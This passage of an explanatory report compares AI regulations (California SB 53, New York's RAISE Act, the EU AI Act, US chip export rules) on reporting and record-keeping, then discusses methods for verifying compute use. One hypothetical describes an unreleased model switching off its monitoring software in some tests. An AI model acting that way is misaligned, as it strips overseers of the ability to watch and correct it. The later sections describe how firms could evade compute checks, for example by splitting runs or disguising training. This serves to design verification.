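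*Jarkesy* still lets agencies decide some cases about "public rights", such as those involving customs duties or immigration. It also left in place a 1977 ruling that allowed OSHA penalties without a jury. Failing to keep a log does not resemble common-law fraud, so an agency may find a fine for it easier to defend than a fine for a false report, but the Court has not decided the point. Settlements can continue because a firm that settles gives up its right to a trial, and the 26 settlements over unrecorded messages in August 2024 came two months after the ruling.

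The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four phone companies to pay about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. On 4 June 2026 the Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the orders were not binding. If a company declines to pay, the Department of Justice has to sue it and prove the whole case again before a jury. Meanwhile no interest accrues, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against the company. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) stresses that the statute itself guaranteed the jury trial.

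At least 11 other federal statutes have similar procedures, according to a brief that the Congressional Research Service cites. More firms may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued, since the Department of Justice has limited staff and other priorities and may never sue them. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency sue in its own name.

### How often agencies use their powers

The U.S. Supreme Court noted in United States v. Morton Salt Co. that agencies sometimes lack the funds to use powers they clearly have. OSHA and the IRS are both examples.

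OSHA reports about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces, or about 4,300 workplaces per inspector. At one inspection every working day, visiting them all would take about 17 years, and most inspections take much longer than a day. The AFL-CIO, which wants more inspectors, estimated in 2025 that federal OSHA would need 185 years to inspect each workplace under its authority once. OSHA inspects dangerous industries and sites with complaints far more often, so a foundry would typically be inspected much sooner than an office.

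The GAO found that the IRS audited 0.9 per cent of individual tax returns for 2010 but 0.25 per cent for 2019. The IRS audits large companies much more often, and in 2024 it planned to raise the rate for corporations with assets above $250 million from 8.8 per cent for tax year 2019 to 22.6 per cent for tax year 2026. Its staff then fell by about a quarter in the first half of 2025, from roughly 102,000 to under 76,000, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official within the IRS who represents taxpayers. Audits of large companies need experienced staff, so the IRS will probably struggle to meet its target.

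Bank examiners visit regularly, which shows that low examination rates are not inevitable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners permanently assigned to the largest banks. Banks pay for much of the examination work through fees, so the examiners' budget depends less on what Congress appropriates each year.

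## Which AI rules combine summaries with retained records

None of the AI rules below gives officials the regular access to a firm's records that bank examiners have. Most require a summary report, and several set a retention period, but the records a firm must keep are often not the ones its summary is based on.

### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

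A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or evading its developer's or user's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

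The law's only periodic report is confidential. Developers often use a model in their own work before they release it, so every three months a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

Because of the word "any", a developer that made no assessment during the quarter can argue that it has nothing to summarise. If a developer sends no summary, the office may not be able to tell whether it has broken the law, whereas a union that sends no annual return plainly has. The developer's framework can partly solve this problem, because it must describe how the developer assesses risks from internal use, and the developer can be fined for not following it. If the framework requires an assessment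 every quarter, a quarter without one is a violation.

### What a Californian developer must keep

Suppose a developer runs 200 tests to see whether an unreleased model will switch off the software that monitors it, and the model does so in three of them. The developer decides that these three tests were unrealistic and reports a low risk in its next summary. An official judging that conclusion would want to read the transcripts of the three tests and see how the developer had set them up.

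SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep the quarterly summary or the transcripts of the February tests. Its five-year retention period applies only to text that a developer redacts from a document it publishes under the law. The quarterly summary isn't published, so the period doesn't apply to it. If the developer redacts a paragraph about the February tests from its public report, it must keep that paragraph but can delete the transcripts.

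The penalty clause also omits the duty to keep the unredacted text. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. If a developer lost the unredacted text, the state could try to argue that the published document was therefore not "compliant".

SB 53 gives nobody an express right to demand the underlying assessments. California's Attorney General could probably still get them, because the state's Government Code gives department heads a general power to subpoena documents in an investigation. But a subpoena would come too late for any transcripts the developer had already deleted under its normal policy.

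No named officer has to certify the summary, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, that is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. It can't deter a single false statement worth more than $1 million to the developer. Smaller developers must also avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

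An employee may be the state's best source of independent evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger. Someone who ran the February tests could say whether the summary described them fairly. Outsiders can't judge that, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

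The law uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to determine which developers it covers, but it doesn't require them to report how much compute they used. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, considering, among other factors, whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep much more. They had to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. It also gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

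Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amended Act is modelled on SB 53 and uses the same thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

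The change in the text matters more than the higher penalty because California's wording doesn't guarantee that the records needed to repeat a test will exist. Under the June 2025 version, an official who doubted the summary of the February tests could have asked an expert to repeat them from the developer's records.

The amended Act creates an office for AI developers within New York's Department of Financial Services, which also examines banks and insurers. The department's staff are therefore used to comparing a firm's reports with its records.

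Illinois SB 315 adds audits to the other two states' approach. An auditor who sees the test transcripts can check a developer's summary even if no official does, but few firms can test the most advanced models. Judging by the experiment in Gujarat, the value of an AI audit will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. It will also depend on whether the state can read the auditor's working papers.

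### The EU's documentation on request

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on records that the developer holds until an official asks for them. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses a systemic risk.

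Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or the provider learns that it will.

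Annex XI, which lists the minimum contents of the documentation, requires the provider to record its compute. The entries include:

- the computing resources used for training, for example the number of FLOP
- the training time
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

These entries are themselves totals. A provider could write that training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 90 days, and Article 53 would not expressly require it to keep the job logs from which it calculated that number. Officials see the documentation only on request, so in that sense it is an underlying record, but an examiner would need more detailed records, such as those logs, to check the compute figure.

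Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could include the job logs, if they still exist. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model when the documents are not enough, or when the office is investigating systemic risks. The office can demand access to the model through an API (an interface for sending it requests from software) or access to the source code.

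This lets the Commission check some claims independently. If a provider reports that its model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, the AI Office can send the model similar requests and count the refusals. But the office can't repeat a 90-day training run to measure the compute used, so it still depends on records for that figure.

The penalties are much larger than California's. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine providers for negligent as well as deliberate violations, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. A 2026 regulation sets out the procedure. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence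 of how it uses them.

The Act doesn't set a period for which a provider based in the EU must keep its documentation. This is odd, because a provider based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Providers that sign it agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years and records of serious incidents for at least five. They also agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk, and to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. These updates are the closest thing the EU has to a periodic summary. Most of the large American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

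### Monthly reports on chips

American export rules now require monthly reports about hardware. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS, the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert the chips to a forbidden buyer. They don't need this licence if they file monthly reports and the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

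The supplier files the report, whether it exports the chips from the United States, re-exports them from a foreign country or transfers them within one. A distributor in Singapore that sells chips to an American cloud company's local subsidiary would therefore have to file. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the duty to the recipient in its opening key points but to the exporter in its body. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also assign it to the supplier.

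According to the National Law Review (2026), the report must include:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock number
- the processing performance and quantity
- the date of the transaction.

The report is due on the first business day of the next month. Dechert notes that the first reports, for transactions since the rule took effect in November, were due on 1 December. A supplier that shipped chips on Monday 30 November had to report them the next day.

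Because the exemption depends on the reports, a supplier that doesn't report a qualifying transaction has probably made an unlicensed transfer. Under American export law, the civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, so failing to report a $40 million sale could lead to a penalty of $80 million. But a supplier files only after a qualifying transaction, so, as with event reporting, a missing report could mean either that there was no transaction or that the supplier didn't report one.

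Part 762 of the export regulations also sets a general five-year retention period for records and lets officials inspect and copy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has combined reports with retained records before. For exports of high-performance computers to certain countries, it required a report after shipment and made exporters keep the related records under part 762. The new monthly reports should therefore be backed by much better records than California's quarterly summaries, including invoices, contracts and shipping documents.

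### Records of who rents the chips

The rule also covers companies that rent computing power. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

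To show that it lacked this knowledge, a supplier has to collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the rule as expecting the supplier to "obtain and be able to provide" this information. The information must cover whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

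If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers therefore can't treat a lack of customer information as evidence that they don't need a licence. The missing information counts against the supplier, as missing time records count against an employer under American wage law, so the supplier gains nothing by avoiding awkward questions.

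However, the accuracy of the supplier's file depends on the data centre's answers. The supplier may have no rental contracts or usage logs, only a questionnaire in which the data centre declares that it has no restricted customers. If the data centre lied, BIS could examine the file and find nothing wrong.

The supplier doesn't send these customer checks to BIS each month. BIS would see them only if it asked, and it couldn't work out from the monthly reports which data centre's customers to ask about.

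### Why a chip transfer tells little about use

Suppose a supplier ships 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is based on the maximum speed the manufacturer claims and the length of the numbers the chip processes. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the monthly report would show a total of about 36 million.

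The report would be the same whether the data centre used the chips to train one large model, rented them to 50 small companies or left them in boxes while it waited for electricity. A transfer happens once and has two parties, so BIS can compare the seller's record with the buyer's. The chips may then be used for years, and often only the operator records that use in detail.

The threshold for restricted companies, 12 million TPP, also measures capacity. The National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's older H100 chips would exceed it. With 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, 12 million TPP corresponds to a maximum of 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer with that capacity would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about ten and a half years to reach California's. A customer can therefore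 be far above the chip rule's limit without coming near either model threshold.

BIS does treat one change of use as a transfer. If the Malaysian data centre starts giving a Chinese company access above the threshold, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

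Operators will therefore have to track how much capacity each customer can use. If two unrelated Chinese companies each have access to 7 million TPP, neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they have 14 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether operators should combine the two. A regulator that wanted a summary report of compute would have to settle this first, or two honest operators could report different totals for the same customers.

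Katten advises operators to track the capacity they allocate to each group of customers across linked sites, and to write audit rights into their contracts. If operators follow this advice, many will soon have something close to the records needed to support a report on compute use. They will keep these records to protect themselves, though, since nobody has to send BIS a regular summary of them.

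BIS does collect this kind of information in one case. The licence duty doesn't apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A supplier relying on this exception must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer can access and what checks the supplier made.

### The limits of the chip rule

The chip rule covers only part of the world's AI hardware. Chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that renting them out falls outside the new control. The monthly report also leaves out chips sent to an American company's data centre in Germany or Japan, because the reporting duty is limited to the five listed countries. An official could not work out from the monthly reports how many chips any large American developer had.

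BIS may not have the authority to ask for more. It said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity to a remote user, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently on the premise that it needed the legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. If BIS's authority over restricted customers is already uncertain, a duty to report everyone's ordinary compute use would be even harder to defend without a new law.

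BIS also claims that some remote access has been illegal for years. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads an older control as covering chips supplied on behalf of a restricted company, including a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. BIS tells companies that violated this control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

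Even if BIS is right about the law, the evidence may be poor. The control dates from October 2023, and operators who relied on BIS's earlier advice had little reason to record what share of their capacity each customer used. Some may now be unable to tell whether they violated the control.

### Proposals that would have covered compute use

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule much closer to a summary report of compute. American companies would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned to within six months. They would also have had to report any computing cluster with fast internal networking and a maximum speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100 chips.

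BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training, its security, who held the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal covered chips inside the United States and what companies were doing with them, so it would have filled two large gaps in today's monthly reports. But it rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and BIS never adopted the proposal.

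The November 2026 rule also ended a programme under which BIS could approve foreign data centres in advance. An approved centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but it had to accept visits from American officials. Those visits would have let officials see the chips and the operator's records together.

Congress has also considered giving the government more access to records. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to join a federal testing programme. They would have to supply code, training data and model parameters on request, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, such as S.5054, will lapse.

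In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that refused to show its auditor a record would violate the accord without breaking the law.

### Where the gaps are

The thresholds decide who has duties under these rules, but most of the rules don't make anyone report the quantity behind them.

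| Rule | Threshold | What it measures | Does the firm report the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (New York uses the same figure) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training, including later fine-tuning | California does not require it |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Total training compute | It notifies the Commission and records the amount in its documentation |
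| US chip rule | More than 12 million TPP | Capacity available to restricted companies | No regular report |
| 2024 US proposal, never adopted | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Training runs and clusters | It would have notified BIS each quarter |

The next table compares the main rules in force with the five parts of the complete arrangement.

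| Part | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | US monthly chip reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary report | Quarterly, on risks from internal use; compute is missing | A public summary of training content; regular safety reports only under the voluntary Code | Monthly, on chip transfers; use is missing |
| Certification | Missing | Missing | Not among the listed contents |
| Retention period | Five years for redacted text; missing for tests and assessments | Ten years for a non-EU provider's documentation, through its representative; missing for job logs | Five years for export records; missing for ordinary use of the chips |
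| Right of examination | Missing from SB 53; the Attorney General has a general subpoena power | Requests for documents and tests of the model | Inspection and copying of export records |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation; missing for lost records | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to twice the value of the transaction in a civil case |

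## How a report of AI compute use could be checked

None of these rules requires a firm to report regularly how much computing it has done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes such a report for cloud providers, the companies that rent out accelerators. Twice a year, a provider would tell BIS or an accredited auditor how many FLOP each customer had used. It would support the figures with billing records, utilisation measurements, and allocation logs, which list the chips each customer had and when.

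The proposal is designed for a rule that doesn't exist yet, a limit on how much computing foreign providers with American chips may supply to certain customers. The chip rule of November 2026 limits the capacity a restricted company can use at any one time, not the total work it does. Avellar and Grunewald rate their report's effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated firm could still evade it. The rating is their judgement, since nobody has tried the report in practice.

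### Turning chip time into FLOP

For each customer, the provider would calculate:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Suppose a training run uses 32,000 AI chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 2.49 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, so the run would fall just under it at 40 per cent utilisation (9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup>) and over it at 45 per cent (1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup>). An examiner can confirm the number of chips and the dates from invoices and logs, but utilisation is much harder to check.

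If a provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default rate or estimate the FLOP from power use. A default of 40 per cent would put every run of this size below the threshold, even one that achieved 45 per cent. A regulator should therefore set the default high, so that a firm with lower utilisation has a reason to measure it and keep the measurements.

Peak speed also needs a definition. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A firm that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit peak in the formula would halve its reported total.

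*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a second method, which starts from the model instead of the chips. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 550 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) needs about 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the firm's records confirm those two numbers, the run above probably achieved 40 per cent utilisation rather than 45. Erben and colleagues suggest using agreement between the two methods as a check. The firm supplies the figures for both, so it could falsify both, but it would have to make its chip logs agree with its records of the model and the data.

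### A one-page quarterly statement

Avellar and Grunewald's report would not cover a developer that runs its own data centres, because such a developer isn't a cloud provider's customer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that firms report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to verify those figures.

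A developer's quarterly statement could fit on one page. The example below is for an invented firm that has 50,000 accelerators and carried out the 90-day run described above. An accelerator-hour is one hour of one accelerator's time, whether or not the chip is busy.

| Line | Amount this quarter | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators held | 50,000 throughout | Invoices, delivery notes, serial numbers, disposal records |
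| Accelerator-hours available | 108.00 million | Number of chips × hours in the quarter |
| Large training runs | 69.12 million hours | Job logs, training code, saved copies of the model |
| Inference | 25.92 million hours | Server logs, model versions, counts of requests |
| Rented to customers | 4.32 million hours | Contracts, allocation logs, bills |
| Smaller experiments and other work | 3.24 million hours | Job logs |
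| Idle or under repair | 4.32 million hours | Fault reports, maintenance records, power readings |
| Unaccounted for | 1.08 million hours (1%) | Hours available minus all the uses above |
| Rented from other firms | None | Suppliers' contracts and bills |
| FLOP for each large run, this quarter and since it began | 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup>, at a measured 40% utilisation | Measurements of utilisation, model size, number of tokens, calculation sheet |

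A named officer would certify the statement. The firm would keep the records for at least five years after the last statement that covers a run, in a system that preserves earlier versions. The statement includes a running total for each model because a long run could otherwise stay below the threshold in every quarter even if its total exceeded it. It gives hours because an examiner can compare them with bills and logs, and FLOP because the legal thresholds are in FLOP.

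### How the figures could mislead

A customer could split a run between providers. If it split a run of 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP evenly between two, each provider would truthfully report 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as financial institutions do to detect fraud. The customer would also have to list the computing it rented in its own statement. An examiner could compare that list with the providers' reports, much as the IAEA compares one plant's shipments with another's receipts. But these checks would fail if the customer rented through two shell companies and nobody had checked who owned them.

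A firm could also spread a training run over many small sites of its own. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. A statement covering only large data centres could miss all of these sites.

Relabelling training as inference is simpler still. If the invented firm moved 10,000 of its 32,000 training accelerators to the inference line, its reported run would shrink from 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 6.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the hours would still add up to the same total. Honest firms might also disagree about what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempted answers and the developer uses their scores to train it further. Producing the answers is inference, but its only purpose is training. Erben and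 colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to changing a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Under that definition, producing the answers would probably count as training.

The total depends on whether repeated calculations are counted. Each training step uses some intermediate results twice, and developers often have the chips recalculate them instead of storing them, to save memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between model FLOP, which count each calculation once, and hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. Recalculating all the intermediate results adds about a third to the count. The same run would then have 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> model FLOP but 1.33 × 10<sup>26</sup> hardware FLOP. The firm could truthfully report either 40 or 53 per cent utilisation, so a reporting rule has to specify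 which count to use.

A dishonest firm could claim to have run a job ten times when it had run it only once, and use the spare computing hours for something else.

A firm's statement can still balance if it leaves out a whole building of chips, just as the books of Iraq's declared nuclear plants could. To find the building, an examiner needs a list of chips from someone else, such as the manufacturer. Even a visit to a declared site may not show whether the chips are there. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, in which inspectors saw non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run, as well as checking their labels and serial numbers.

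### Compute accounting and the nuclear material balance

Baker and colleagues use the term compute accounting for comparing a firm's declared uses with the total work its chips did. The firm passes if the unexplained remainder is too small for a serious violation. For the invented firm, the calculation in hours is:

Unaccounted hours = 108.00 million available − 106.92 million declared = 1.08 million

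At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.08 million hours is enough for about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold. But for a firm with a million such accelerators, 1 per cent of a year's hours would allow about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than California's threshold. A regulator should therefore limit the unexplained amount in FLOP as well as in per cent.

The calculation resembles a nuclear plant's material balance. The available hours correspond to the uranium that should be in the plant, and the declared hours correspond to the uranium the operator can show is there. In both cases a small gap may be a measurement error, but in a large enough facility a gap of a small percentage can be a dangerous amount.

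However, an inspector who doubts a figure for uranium can weigh the material again, whereas nobody can measure computing after it has happened. An examiner of compute use has to rely on records or measurements made at the time.

A kilogram of uranium is also the same amount whether it is recorded or weighed, while an accelerator-hour can represent very different amounts of computation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent.

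Someone who diverts uranium also has to take it out of the plant, which leaves less behind, whereas a firm can divert computing without moving any chips. The result is easy to carry. At two bytes per parameter, a 550-billion-parameter model takes up 1.1 terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive.

Baker and colleagues think chips are easier to account for than the other inputs to AI development. Electricity and water have many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide and have fewer innocent uses.

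### Hours hidden in slow work

A statement with no unaccounted hours can still conceal a training run if the firm claims that its declared work took longer than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many hours an efficient firm would have needed:

Hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × achievable utilisation)

The invented firm declared 69.12 million hours for its large run. If an examiner thinks a competent firm could have achieved 50 per cent utilisation, the run accounts for only 55.30 million of those hours. The firm could have performed another 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at that rate in the other 13.82 million hours, well above the EU's threshold.

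But the firm may have worked less efficiently than the examiner expected, and an examiner who treated every inefficient run as suspicious would raise many false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what similar firms achieve in practice, and offering slower firms technical help.

They also describe two ways to use physical measurements. An examiner could estimate the number of hardware FLOP from the chips' power use, but this is difficult because power use also depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed, memory traffic and cooling. Meta, for example, found that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Alternatively, the examiner could check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work. A firm might defeat this check by making its work run faster while keeping the same pattern.

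### Comparing logs with bills and power

An examiner could begin with records that firms already have:

1. Match a random sample of serial numbers in the racks to the firm's invoices and the sellers' records.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the quarter.
3. Add up the job logs, including idle time and repairs, and compare the total with the hours available.
4. Compare rented hours with the bills that customers paid.
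5. Compare the activity in the logs with the electricity the data centre bought.

Ansari rates collecting cloud providers' billing records and operating data as possible now, because providers already use them to charge customers and detect fraud. It is less clear how well these records would reveal deliberate lies. Ansari notes that nobody has tested how accurate cloud providers' reports are when someone is trying to evade them.

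Suppose a firm reports that 10,000 accelerators sat idle all quarter when they were training a model. If each uses 1 kilowatt more when busy, the data centre consumes an extra 21.6 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. The electricity bill would probably show this difference. The bill would be much less useful if the firm had labelled the same training as inference, since inference also uses a lot of power. It would also leave out any power from the site's own generators.

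Software can sometimes distinguish the two kinds of work. Ansari cites classifiers that used data such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That result applies when firms cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on disguised work. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly detects training, but two studies later that year reported false-alarm rates.

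*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a site's power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. The method tracks this rhythm even as its speed drifts, and it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. On simulated data-centre power, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at sites that had declared inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

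The researchers also simulated eight ways to hide training, of which only one worked well. By varying the amount of work in each cycle as much as possible, an operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, an operator who hid training this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. The increase may not be as large for a frontier model, and real data centres may not behave like the simulated ones.

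This method would help most at a site where the firm claims to do no training. It can detect training, but it can't distinguish a run of 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from one of 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test on real hardware. The researchers used a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in a cable without touching the conductor, to record 23.4 hours of current flowing to a GPU. They first recorded the work that the operator had declared, then looked for anything that didn't match. Their monitor detected all 188 episodes in which someone had inserted training between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

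The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate, separate monitors on 50,000 accelerators would raise about 136,000 false alarms a day. An examiner would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on them.

The reference recording is the method's weak point. When the researchers left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. The SEC made a similar mistake in 1992 when it got the records for checking Madoff's trades from Madoff himself. An examiner should therefore make the recording with work that the examiner has chosen and watched.

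### Re-running part of the training

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, so that they can resume after a failure. A regulator could require them to keep these as underlying records. An examiner would then proceed as follows:

1. Choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
2. Load the earlier one onto computers that the firm can't tamper with.
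3. Repeat the training between them, with the same code and the same data in the same order.
4. Compare the result with the later checkpoint.

The idea isn't new. Baker and colleagues trace it to work by Jia and others in 2021 and by Shavit in 2023.

If the firm saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints during its 69.12 million-hour run, repeating ten randomly chosen intervals between them would take about 691,000 accelerator-hours, or 29 days on a cluster of 1,000 accelerators. This would probably reveal widespread falsification but would miss a single false interval 99 times in 100.

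The repeat can also expose exaggerated hours. If the log gives 69,000 accelerator-hours for an interval and the examiner needs only 55,000 on the same type of chip, the firm has either worked inefficiently or hidden something. A small cluster often achieves higher utilisation than a large one, so the examiner has to allow for this.

Repeating a training computation honestly may give a slightly different result, because accelerators round numbers as they calculate and don't always add them in the same order. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is therefore hard to use with training that developers have optimised for speed. Its method compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters, and accepts differences up to a limit that the researchers set by experiment. Too strict a limit would lead to honest firms being accused, but loosening it would give a dishonest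 firm more room to cheat.

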